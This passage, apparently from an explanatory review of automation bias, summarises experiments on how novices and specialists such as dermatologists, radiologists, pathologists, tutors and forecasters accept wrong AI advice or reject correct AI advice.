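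The evidence on order is weaker than the study's publicity suggests. Xu told Columbia DBMI that people who saw the recommendation first, including physicians, tended to become more deferential. In the preprint, the share of deferential lay people was on average 8.4 percentage points higher in the AI-first order, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, with language-model explanations, but the supplementary analysis found no significant effect of order for physicians either. The abstract reports worse outcomes in the AI-first order when the AI was wrong, but across all photographs, accuracy on the second answer was practically the same in both orders for both groups.

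### Tutors and online participants

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, avoided the problem of unequal tasks. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participation, to judge whether a tutor's message to a student was effective praise. The training scheme defines this as sincere, specific praise for effort instead of ability, so "Good job" would not qualify.

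Each participant judged 20 messages without AI and 20 under each of four AI displays. One display showed only GPT-4's verdict, and the others added written reasons, highlighted phrases, or both. The AI was right on 16 of every 20 messages. The researchers made sure it was right on the first five so that early errors would not put people off, but this may also have encouraged trust.

Averaged over the four AI displays, the results were as follows:

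| | Tutors | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy with AI | 71.6% | 75.5% |
| Rejected correct advice | 18.1% | 10.8% |
| Followed wrong advice | 69.6% | 79.6% |

As the usual account predicts, the professionals overrode correct advice more often, and the beginners followed wrong advice more often. But the groups differed only in how readily they followed the AI, and were equally poor at telling wrong advice from correct advice. These rates give a d′ of about 0.40 for the tutors and 0.41 for the online participants.

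Following the AI's advice more often improved accuracy here because the AI was right 80% of the time. The online participants' accuracy was about 7 percentage points higher than the tutors' when the AI was right and about 10 points lower when it was wrong. If both groups had responded to advice in the same way as they did here, but the AI had been right less than about 58% of the time, the tutors would have been more accurate overall.

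Some of the agreement with wrong advice reflected errors that participants would have made anyway. Without AI, both groups misjudged more than half of the messages that the AI got wrong, presumably because those messages were difficult. Seeing the AI's verdict raised the error rate on them from 52% to 66% among tutors, and from 54% to 76% among online participants. The verdict still affected online participants more strongly, though by less than one might infer from the figure of 79.6%.

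The tutors had expert credentials, but without AI they were no more accurate than the online participants. Their average age was 22, and both groups had just completed the same training module on praise. The study therefore provides little evidence about how greater skill affects reliance on AI, but it shows that people with a professional title followed the AI less than people of similar skill without one. Chen and colleagues suggest that the tutors were skeptical of the AI or confident in their own expertise. The online participants were also 17 years older on average, which could also have contributed.

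### Players sorted by measured skill

An earlier experiment sorted people by how well they did the task. For *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues recruited 58 players of Stall Catchers, an online game in which volunteers help with Alzheimer's research. Players watch a short video of a blood vessel in a mouse's brain and decide whether the blood is flowing or has stalled. After a practice round, each player judged 40 videos alone. They then practiced with a simulated AI and judged another 40 with its advice, which was right exactly 75% of the time.

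The researchers divided the players into three groups according to their accuracy alone:

| Group | Accuracy alone | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low performers (16) | 51% | 77% | 36% | 67% |
| Middle performers (33) | 68% | 77% | 60% | 74% |
| High performers (9) | 88% | 91% | 80% | 88% |

In the table, the weakest players accepted wrong advice most often, which fits the usual account of novices. But the strongest players rejected correct advice least often, contrary to the usual account of experts. Discrimination between correct and wrong advice (d′) rose from about 0.4 in the low group to 1.0 in the middle group and 2.2 in the high group.

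However, there were only nine high performers, and they may not have used the advice much. Ignoring it would have given them about 88% in both middle columns, close to their actual 91% and 80%. Their accuracy was 88% both times, so they seem to have known most of the answers already.

Low performers gained the most, but their largest remaining loss came from rejecting correct advice. Alone, these beginners scored at about chance, so they would have done best by following the AI on every video, which would have given them 75%. Instead they rejected correct advice on 17% of videos and corrected wrong advice on only 9%. Their improvement is unlikely to be just a recovery from an unlucky first score, because they also scored only 53% in the practice round.

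Among the middle performers, 20 improved with the AI, two stayed the same and 11 got worse. Six players, all in this group, said they had ignored the advice, and four of them did worse than before. If they did ignore it, the advice cannot have caused their decline, so some of the group's losses were probably due to chance. Still, Inkpen and colleagues plausibly argue that people who are roughly as accurate as the AI can gain from it only by judging well which of its recommendations to accept.

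### Advice that was almost always wrong

None of these experiments shows clearly why novices accept wrong advice, because accepting advice from a mostly accurate AI is often sensible. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (July 2026), Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro removed this reason to accept advice by making the advice almost always wrong. Their five experiments gave a total of 3,132 participants six questions each about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could decline to answer any question.

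The researchers chose questions about details that few texts mention, because language models tend to get these wrong. They also chose an error-prone model, Step 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. The experiments therefore show what people do when a system confidently gives wrong answers, not how often current AI systems mislead people.

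In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, while people who could consult the AI declined 6% of the time. A replication found 44% and 3%. Across the later experiments, when no money was at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of questions correctly and people with AI 9.2%. Many people must therefore have given up a correct answer they would otherwise have reached, rather than only using the advice to fill gaps in their knowledge.

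In the one experiment that measured confidence, people without AI rated theirs at 29.6 out of 100 on average, and people with AI rated theirs at 75.9.

Three of the experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining. The results were as follows:

| | Correct without AI | Correct with AI | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
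|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, no money at stake | 28% | 10% | 17% | 1% |
| Advice on request, money at stake | 33% | 17% | 21% | 2% |
| Advice on request, no money at stake (repeat) | 28% | 11% | 32% | 2% |
| Advice on request, money at stake (repeat, with reminders) | 27% | 16% | 41% | 8% |
| Automatic advice, no money at stake | 27% | 7% | 35% | 1% |
| Automatic advice, money at stake | 27% | 14% | 39% | 7% |

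People with AI advice did better when money was at stake, but still not as well as people without the advice. Where the advice was optional, participants also asked for it slightly less often when money was at stake, for example on 4.5 questions out of six instead of 5.3. The researchers had predicted that money would make people decline more often and that AI would weaken this effect. The second prediction failed because money and access to AI affected the rate of declining largely independently.

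Participants who believed that the AI was usually right had good reason to use its answers, even with money at stake. When a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, answering is the better choice whenever the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following advice this bad cannot count as sensible delegation, but the participants did not know how bad it was. They never saw the name of the model, and most people's experience is that a chatbot answers simple factual questions well. In these experiments the AI was not usually right, and the results do not show whether an AI whose advice was usually correct would reduce "I don't know" answers as much.

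All the participants were lay people, so these experiments can't show whether film experts would have resisted the advice. They do help explain why people without special knowledge often accept it.

### Why novices follow wrong advice

The simplest explanation is that novices know too little to check the advice independently. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu told Adam Zewe of MIT News that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and tests the AI's answer against it, while a non-expert may form an opinion from the AI's explanation. The Stall Catchers results fit this explanation best, since the players' ability to reject wrong advice rose steadily with their skill. The tutors had a credential but no extra skill, and they were no better than anyone else at telling wrong advice from correct advice.

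Lack of knowledge makes errors hard to catch, but it does not explain why many people in the film experiments abandoned answers they would have got right on their own. Lay people in the dermatology study did the same, judging moles correctly more often alone than after wrong advice.

Anchoring on the AI's answer may add to over-reliance when people see that answer first, but it can't explain why people in the dermatology study gave up their own answers. Anchoring means that people adjust too little from the first answer they see, and it is the usual argument for letting them decide before they see the AI's advice. The losses in the study appeared in that human-first order, where people's own judgment was the first anchor and many still abandoned it.

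Explanations may persuade people because they sound reasonable. In one of the dermatology cases, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma. The language model's explanation included the statement that "the shape of one half does not match the other half." This was accurate, and participants had just learned in the tutorial that asymmetry is a warning sign, but they lacked the experience to know that harmless moles can be asymmetrical too. Xu and colleagues report that the explanations rarely contained invented features and more often cited real but ambiguous ones.

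Participants also judged the explanations poorly. Three dermatologists rated each explanation for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, lay people gained more from language-model text than from poor heat maps or poorly matched photographs. In the tutoring study, written reasons made people accept more advice, both correct and wrong, while highlighted phrases had no significant effect on either. The film experiments are less informative on this point because they did not compare fluent answers with clumsy ones.

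People may also accept advice to save effort. The effect of small payments in the film experiments suggests that some participants could have done better but had not tried. Marcoccia and colleagues compare this with an experiment in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, by Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000). Participants held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than others. Skitka and colleagues attributed omission errors to lapses in vigilance, and commission errors to failing to consider other information or believing that the automated aid had better judgment. Accountability might make people check other information more carefully, but those who check and still believe the aid will make the same error.

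Saving effort only partly explains why people accept wrong AI advice. Even with money at stake, people in the film experiments were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate with AI than without it. In the tutoring study, participants took about 6 or 7 seconds per message when they saw only the AI's verdict. When they also saw written reasons, they took 10 to 12 seconds and accepted more wrong advice.

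Misplaced confidence can mean trusting the AI too much or becoming too sure of one's final answer. The film experiments found the second on a large scale, but the dermatology study did not. Lay people's confidence in that study rose by only about 1.5 points with AI, although wrong advice often misled them. People can therefore follow bad advice without feeling especially sure about it, much as Skitka's students followed an aid whose reliability they underestimated. Language-model explanations did make confidence a less reliable sign of accuracy when the AI was wrong.

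Confidence in AI may also depend on how much people know about AI, as distinct from how much they know about the task. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants did an identification task in a national security scenario, with help from a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias was most evident among those who knew a little about AI and leveled off among those who knew the most. Overconfidence and task difficulty also affected the results.

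On that evidence, complete beginners are not the most inclined to defer to AI, and a short introduction to the technology could make some of them trust it more than they should. However, the finding concerns general knowledge of AI. A dermatologist who knows little about how AI works may still recognize a harmless mole, while a programmer who understands the system well may be unable to check its diagnosis.

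## Experiments that give specialists wrong advice

If novices follow wrong advice mainly because they cannot check it, people who do the task well alone should resist it. The primary care physicians in the dermatology study seemed to resist it, but they were right so seldom without AI that wrong advice could hardly lower their accuracy. A better test gives specialists the kind of case they handle every day. Because good AI systems are rarely wrong, researchers usually show participants a false recommendation and tell them it comes from an AI system.

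### Radiologists reading mammograms

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to BI-RADS categories, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. A fictitious AI system suggested the right category for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and the wrong category for 12 of the next 40.

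| Experience | Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of experience, resisted wrong suggestions better than less experienced radiologists. They still gave the wrong category more than half the time when the AI was wrong.

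The experiment also bears on the claim that experts are more likely than novices to override correct advice. Each mammogram had only one correct category, so a radiologist who chose a different one after a correct suggestion had overridden correct advice. All three groups did this about 18% to 20% of the time. The very experienced radiologists were therefore no more prone to this error than the inexperienced ones, although their group of five was a small sample.

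As the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging noted, the researchers did not test the radiologists without AI. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been so hard that the radiologists would have misread them without AI too.

A July 2026 study in *Radiology*, led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham, made that comparison using a commercial system's real errors. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes the results. Ten readers judged 60 cases alone, and again six weeks later with the AI. The AI had failed to flag a cancer in 14 of the cases. On those, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI. These misses were omission errors. Eye-tracking cameras showed that readers also looked at the images slightly less closely.

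However, readers did better with the AI on the 14 healthy cases it wrongly flagged, clearing 39% instead of 21%. Both changes mean they recalled fewer patients in the second session. Some of the lost sensitivity may therefore reflect a general reluctance to recall patients, which could have come from the AI's low scores for doubtful spots or from reading the cases a second time.

Experience may protect people better against false alarms than against omissions. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulging arteries) in brain scans. When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable with or without the AI.

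An older mammography study found that software could hurt the best readers most. The study, by Povyakalo and colleagues, examined computer-aided detection, an earlier kind of software for marking suspicious spots. The software raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the least discriminating readers and lowered it by 14.5 points among the six most discriminating, according to the summary in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026). One possible reason is that a specialist can examine a marked spot and dismiss it, but nothing draws attention to a cancer the software missed. This would hurt the best readers most because they would have found more of those cancers on their own.

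### Wrong advice labeled as human or AI

Specialists might follow wrong advice from anyone, in which case the problem would have little to do with automation. Gaube and colleagues tested this in 2021 with advice written by people, labeling some of it as AI advice. According to Roy and colleagues, wrong advice made clinicians less accurate whichever label it carried.

The label did matter in a *PNAS Nexus* experiment, but only for one kind of error. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked education experts to review identical student work with a score that was deliberately too harsh or too lenient and randomly labeled as human or AI. The experts could then revise the score.

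When the score was too harsh, the experts' revised marks were 22% further from the objective rating if the score carried the AI label rather than the human label. For example, a revised mark that was 5 points too low under the human label would be 6.1 points too low under the AI label. When the score was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference.

Goulas and colleagues estimate that over half of the effect arose because experts credited the harsh algorithm with more ability and responsibility. This explanation is less certain than the effect, because the researchers randomly assigned the labels but not the experts' beliefs. Every score was wrong, so the experiment cannot show whether the AI label would also have made experts accept more correct scores.

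Specialists can also judge AI advice more critically than human advice. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader reviewed an initial opinion from either an AI or a person. When the initial opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion had come from the AI. But the AI's mistakes may have differed from the human readers' and been easier to spot. Goulas and colleagues avoided this problem by presenting the same wrong score as coming from either an AI or a person.

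### Physicians trained to question AI

Explaining AI advice and teaching specialists about AI's weaknesses might help them notice when the advice is wrong. Jabbour and colleagues tested explanations in a 2023 experiment with written cases. According to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

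Qazi, Ali and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan for a randomized trial, published in *NEJM AI* in 2026 as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions. They could use conventional resources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

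Three other physicians, who did not know which group each participant was in, scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. This difference is an average over all six patients, although only three had flawed recommendations. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the flawed recommendations lowered scores by about 28 points on the patients that had them.

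Twenty hours of training did not make these physicians immune to flawed recommendations. The trial cannot show whether the training helped, because it had no untrained group. It also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed recommendations were worse than none. *AI Consilium* reports that a trial by Everett and colleagues, which did compare diagnosis with and without AI, found that AI improved clinicians' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

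Professional training may have a different effect from training about AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice, so the cadets may have been warier of advice in general without being better at judging it.

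### Pathologists and a program's own errors

Rosbach and colleagues used a working AI program in their tumor-cell experiment and did not alter its errors. The program was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. They counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the proportion of tumor cells needed for direct DNA sequencing.

The 28 experts made 560 estimates with the program's help. In 67 of them, the expert switched to the program's side of the cutoff, which corrected an error 29 times and created one 38 times. Yet the program also reduced the typical error from about 14 percentage points to 12. Whether it helped therefore depends on whether the laboratory needs an accurate percentage or only needs to know which side of the cutoff the percentage falls on.

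The 7% rate of automation bias is the 38 reversals divided by all 560 estimates, including those where the program was right. The program was probably on the wrong side of the cutoff for no more than half of the images. If so, at least 14% of its wrong figures were followed by the reversal of a correct judgment. Some of these reversals might have happened anyway, since people's estimates vary from one session to the next and no group repeated the task without AI.

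Time pressure made the experts rely on the program more. For half of the images they had only ten seconds, and their average reliance, on a scale much like the weight of advice, rose from 0.48 to 0.54. Reversals occurred in 19 of 280 estimates both with and without the timer. The resulting errors were larger under time pressure (about 28 percentage points instead of 19), but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance.

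Reliance fell by about 0.06 with each step up the study's four experience bands, which ran from under five years to over 15. The lowest and highest bands therefore differed by about 0.18, though only two participants were in the lowest.

The pathologists gave better advice more weight. When the program was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, its figure had a weight of 0.74 in a statistical model of their final estimates, compared with 0.30 when it was further away. This difference probably overstates how well they told good advice from bad. A pathologist whose first estimate was far off will tend to do better on a second try, and so end up nearer to an accurate figure from the program even without looking at it.

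### Twelve harms in 5,264 diagnoses

A lung pathology trial seems to show a much smaller danger. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight board-certified pathologists diagnosed 658 cases both with and without the AI system PulmoFoundation. The two rounds were four weeks apart, and half of the pathologists used the AI in the first round. Their accuracy rose from 83.2% without the AI to 91.7% across the 5,264 diagnoses they made with it. The AI alone was 97.7% accurate.

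The AI displayed a wrong prediction for 120 of the 5,264 diagnoses. The researchers counted a strict harm only if the pathologist had been right without the AI and then adopted its wrong prediction. This happened 12 times, which can look negligible or serious depending on the denominator:

| Measure | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harms per diagnosis | 12 of 5,264 | 0.2% |
| Harms per wrong prediction | 12 of 120 | 10% |
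| Harms per wrong prediction where the pathologist had been right alone | 12 of 34 | 35% |
| Wrong predictions that the pathologist's final diagnosis matched | 93 of 120 | 77.5% |

The rate per diagnosis is low because harm requires three things to happen together. The AI has to be wrong, which happened in 2.3% of diagnoses. The pathologist has to have been right when working alone, which was true in 28% of the diagnoses the AI got wrong. The pathologist then has to switch to the wrong answer, which happened in 35% of those cases. Multiplying the three percentages gives 0.2%.

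A hospital needs the rate per diagnosis to know how often the AI will turn a correct diagnosis into a wrong one. The rates per wrong prediction are more informative about whether pathologists can catch the AI's errors, and they give reason for concern.

Without the AI, the pathologists were right on 83% of all cases but on only 28% of those the AI got wrong. The pathologists and the AI therefore tended to get the same cases wrong, which is why 81 of the 93 diagnoses that matched a wrong AI prediction had already been wrong without the AI. A human check adds little safety when the errors overlap this way.

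These rates are also imprecise. Every pathologist saw every case, so the 120 wrong predictions came from 15 cases. Pathologists adopted 46% of the wrong predictions when distinguishing primary tumors from ones that had spread, but 92% when identifying the type of lung cancer. All 15 cases were among the third on which the AI was least confident, but the pathologists could not see the AI's confidence.

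The pathologists rejected correct advice 344 times, nearly four times as often as they followed wrong advice. Only 26 of their 371 overrides produced the right diagnosis. None of the eight pathologists was as accurate with the AI as the AI was alone.

Individual scores imply that the four junior pathologists, who had less than five years of subspecialty experience, made at least 252 of these 344 detrimental overrides. On the usual account, the senior pathologists should have made most of them. The juniors were wrong more often without AI, so they had more mistaken diagnoses to hold on to. The AI cut errors by about half in both groups, from 642 to 312 among the juniors and from 241 to 126 among the seniors, so there is no sign here that experience made pathologists harder to correct.

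### What planted errors can and cannot show

The main advantage of planting errors is that researchers can show correct advice to one specialist and wrong advice on the same case to another, so any difference between the groups must come from the advice or from chance. Planting errors is also efficient. The lung trial yielded 120 responses to wrong predictions from 5,264 diagnoses, whereas the 27 radiologists in the mammography experiment gave 324 responses to wrong suggestions on just 12 images.

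The results are good evidence that wrong advice can mislead specialists, but poor evidence of how often it does so in practice. The advice was wrong for 30% of the test mammograms, for half of the patients in the flawed group of the physician trial, and for all of the student work. In the lung trial, by contrast, the AI was wrong about once in 44 diagnoses.

Planted errors can also fall on easier cases than an AI's own errors, which tend to occur on difficult cases that specialists often get wrong too. If a researcher had planted wrong predictions at random in 30% of the lung diagnoses, the pathologists would have been right on their own in about 83% of those cases. If they had still switched 35% of the time, the harm rate would have been about 9% of diagnoses, nearly 40 times the rate in the trial, even though they were no more inclined to defer. They might well have switched less often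 on easy cases, but the harm rate would probably still have been much higher than in the trial.

Frequent errors can also bias an experiment in the other direction. Specialists who notice several mistakes in an afternoon may start checking everything, whereas those who use a system that is almost always right have less reason to check. An experiment could therefore overestimate harms per case while underestimating how readily specialists accept a rare error.

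Specialists in these experiments often lack information they would have at work. Rosbach and colleagues showed image patches without the patient's clinical background or other views of the slide, and acknowledge that this made the task less realistic. With an earlier scan or a note about symptoms, a specialist could spot a wrong suggestion. The physicians in the ChatGPT trial had written case descriptions, but they could not examine the patient or ask further questions.

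In these experiments, no patient suffers if a participant makes a mistake. People may therefore take less care, or they may take more because they know that researchers are watching. But clinicians also accept wrong advice when treating real patients. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease consultations, cites a study of automated readings of electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. When the software wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in about a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, the error led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

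## Experiments on why experts discount correct advice

In the lung pathology trial, specialists rejected correct advice nearly four times as often as they followed wrong advice. The usual explanations for such detrimental overrides are that experts trust themselves too much and that they want to stay in control. Psychologists have tested both explanations, mostly with forecasting tasks and quizzes, where they can check every answer.

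### Baseball fans and a simple rule

The classic evidence comes from Arkes, Dawes and Christensen's *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task* (1986), which Sieck and Arkes (2005) describe in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*. Participants took a quiz on the rules of baseball. For each of 19 seasons, they then picked which of three players they thought had won the Most Valuable Player award, using the players' batting averages, home runs, runs batted in and team standings. The researchers told them that always choosing the player whose team had finished highest would give the right answer about 75% of the time.

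Participants who did well on the quiz used this rule less and picked fewer winners than those who did badly, yet felt more confident. Stronger motivation made participants use the rule even less, so it did not help.

The researchers measured expertise with a quiz on the rules of baseball, which does not test skill at predicting awards. They also could not assign people to know more about baseball, so the knowledgeable group may have differed in other ways, such as how much they enjoyed working out the answers themselves.

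*The illusion of knowledge* (2007) comes closer to isolating the effect of knowledge by comparing basketball fans' predictions with and without team names. Knowing the names made the fans more confident but less accurate, because they relied less on statistical cues and tended to bet on familiar teams against the odds. In an experiment with real bets, fans who knew the names earned less but still believed the names had helped.

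### Security professionals and weight on advice

The most cited experiment on professionals is the last of six in Logg, Minson and Moore's *Algorithm appreciation* (2019). It compared 70 people who worked in US national security with 301 members of the public recruited online. Participants made an estimate, saw advice and could then revise their estimate. The researchers measured the weight on advice, which is how far a person moves toward the advice as a share of the distance between their first estimate and the advice.

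One task was to guess a man's weight from a photograph, and the advice was 163 pounds. Suppose someone first guesses 183 pounds and changes to 177 after seeing the advice. They have moved 6 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, so their weight on advice is 0.3. The man actually weighed 164 pounds, so their error falls from 19 pounds to 13. Moving halfway would have reduced it to 9, and adopting the advice fully would have reduced it to 1.

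The other three tasks were forecasts. The advice came from a forecasting tournament, and the researchers randomly labeled it as the work of other forecasters or of an algorithm. They gave each forecast a Brier score, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (completely wrong). An answer of "50%" always scores 0.5.

| Forecast | Advice | Outcome | Score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla delivers over 80,000 electric cars in 2016 | 20% likely | Did not happen (76,230 cars) | 0.08 |
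| A North American country, the EU or a member state imposes sanctions over a cyberattack by the end of 2016 | 12% likely | Happened on December 29 | 1.55 |
| The UK formally starts leaving the EU before July 2017 | 54% likely | Happened in March | 0.42 |

The security professionals gave the advice a weight of less than 0.3, whether it was labeled as human or algorithmic. Members of the public gave it more weight, especially when they thought it came from an algorithm. The two groups forecast about equally well when the advice was labeled as human, but the public forecast better when it was labeled as algorithmic. Logg and colleagues conclude that discounting the advice made the professionals less accurate.

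The evidence that experts discount advice in general is stronger than the evidence that doing so makes them less accurate. On the sanctions question, answering "50%" would have scored far better than following the advice. Averaged over all three forecasts, the advice scored 0.68, which is also worse than answering "50%" every time. That may be bad luck, since events with a 12% chance sometimes happen, but three forecasts are too few to tell.

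The researchers defined experts by occupation and did not select them for forecasting skill. The professionals' average rating of how often they made forecasts at work was 3.7 on a scale from 1 ("barely ever") to 7 ("multiple times a day"), compared with 2.3 for the public.

### A discount on all advice or a dislike of algorithms

Someone who dislikes algorithms should give less weight to advice labeled as an algorithm's than to the same advice labeled as a person's. The security professionals discounted both, so they did not fit this pattern. The public gave more weight to the algorithm's advice. In earlier experiments by Logg and colleagues, participants gave an average weight of 0.45 to an algorithm's advice and 0.30 to other people's when they guessed how heavy the man was. The averages were 0.37 and 0.21 when they predicted the chart positions of songs, and 0.38 and 0.26 when they predicted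 romantic attraction. The researchers asked 119 academics to predict the results on attraction, and on average the academics expected people to favor human advice.

Another experiment separated distrust of algorithms from trust in oneself. Participants estimated how a US state ranked for airline passengers, and chose in advance whose estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm's, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. Participants had about the same confidence in the algorithm in both cases, but more confidence in themselves than in another participant. Much of what looks like aversion to algorithms may therefore be a preference for one's own judgment.

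Even people who favor algorithms can give them too little weight. In another experiment with 671 participants, the human advice came from one randomly chosen person, and the algorithm's advice combined the estimates of 314 people. Participants moved their estimates 24% of the way toward the person's advice and 34% of the way toward the algorithm's. To be as accurate as possible, they should have moved about halfway toward the person's advice and nearly all the way toward the algorithm's.

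The term "algorithm aversion" comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), which makes a narrower claim than many later writers attribute to it. Participants who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate on average than they were. They were more forgiving of mistakes made by themselves or other participants. Logg and colleagues point out that people in the same experiments who had not seen the algorithm's results either preferred it or had no clear preference.

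This matters for professionals because anyone who uses a system every day will see it fail. Suppose an algorithm is wrong in 20 of every 100 cases and a doctor in 30. A doctor who abandons the algorithm after its first mistake will make ten more errors per 100 cases than one who keeps following it. It is reasonable to trust a system less after a mistake, but the doctor should compare its whole record with their own. Dijkstra's 1999 study, which Logg and colleagues cite, found that people still preferred a computer's arguments after seeing it err, so the reaction is not universal.

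How researchers describe the advisers can also reverse the result. In *Who Is the Expert?*, Hou and Jung (2021) produced algorithm appreciation in one experiment and algorithm aversion in another by changing only the descriptions of the human and the algorithm. Participants favored whichever adviser seemed more competent. An experiment that compares an algorithm only with "a person", or only with "an experienced specialist", therefore can't establish a general preference for humans or algorithms.

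Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, asked people to forecast geopolitical events. Participants said they preferred human advice about politics and algorithmic advice about economics, but these preferences did not predict whether or how they used the advice.

### Reasons people favor their own judgment

In 2000, the psychologists Yaniv and Kleinberger suggested that people discount advice because they know the reasons behind their own opinion but often see only the adviser's conclusion. A forecaster who has spent an hour reading about Tesla's factories can list several reasons for predicting strong sales, while advice of "20%" comes with none. If this is correct, explanations should make people give advice more weight. In the dermatology and tutoring experiments, explanations increased the weight people gave to both correct and wrong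 advice.

Overconfidence is another explanation, and Sieck and Arkes tested it. They asked undergraduates to imagine that they were lawyers predicting whether potential jurors supported assisted suicide for the terminally ill. For each juror, students could click a button to see a statistical equation's prediction, which was right about 74% of the time on new cases. In the first experiment, students clicked for fewer than half of the jurors. They were right about 65% of the time, compared with 61% or 62% for students without the equation.

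Afterwards, the students estimated how often they had been right when they disagreed with the equation. Those who had received no feedback estimated 61%, but had been right about 24% of the time. Those who had learned the correct answer after each juror in a first round estimated 49%, but had been right about 25% of the time. This feedback had not made them less overconfident during the task.

In the third experiment, some students saw a summary of their average confidence and accuracy, and had to work out how much to adjust their confidence. A separate check showed that this exercise lowered confidence without improving judgment. These students then consulted the equation for 68% of jurors, compared with 48% in the other group, and their accuracy was 68% rather than 64%. Because the researchers changed confidence experimentally, this is better evidence of cause and effect than the baseball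 study. But the participants were undergraduates with no expertise, so overconfidence can make novices neglect good advice too.

*Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* compared experts and non-experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The experts were less overconfident overall, but they were at least as confident as non-experts in their wrong answers. This could lead experts to override correct advice, because an expert who is usually right to feel sure will feel just as sure in some of the cases where they are wrong.

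Criticism may make experts more likely to discount correct advice. Rutgers' *Expertise as a Liability?* reports six studies in which experts were more likely than novices to make overconfident predictions after learning they had been wrong. The data included finance chiefs' predictions of stock market returns and baseball umpires' calls. However, an AI system's disagreement doesn't prove that an expert is wrong, so experts may react to it differently.

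People who feel sure of a judgment sometimes still revise it when an AI system disagrees. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, asked 377 US residents to judge whether people in photographs were over 21, before and after seeing an AI recommendation. Participants changed their estimates most when they had been nearly certain and the AI contradicted them.

People may also discount advice because they believe they know something the adviser does not. The basketball fans did have extra information, since the statistics did not include the teams' names, but they wrongly assumed it would improve their predictions. In Meehl's broken-leg example, by contrast, the extra fact is enough to justify overriding the prediction.

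### How much people value control

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its answer, even slightly. Limiting the size of the adjustment also limits the harm from a bad override. If a manager can change a sales forecast of 100 bottles by at most five, the change can add at most five bottles to the error.

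*Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) measured how people trade control against better outcomes. In three experiments with about 210 participants each, people chose between an algorithm and a human expert to make a decision for them. The options varied in whether the participant had the final say and in how good the outcome was. Investment options promised a return of 21% or 3%, and dating options offered a match accuracy of 95% or 75%.

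The table shows how much of the variation in people's preferences each feature explained.

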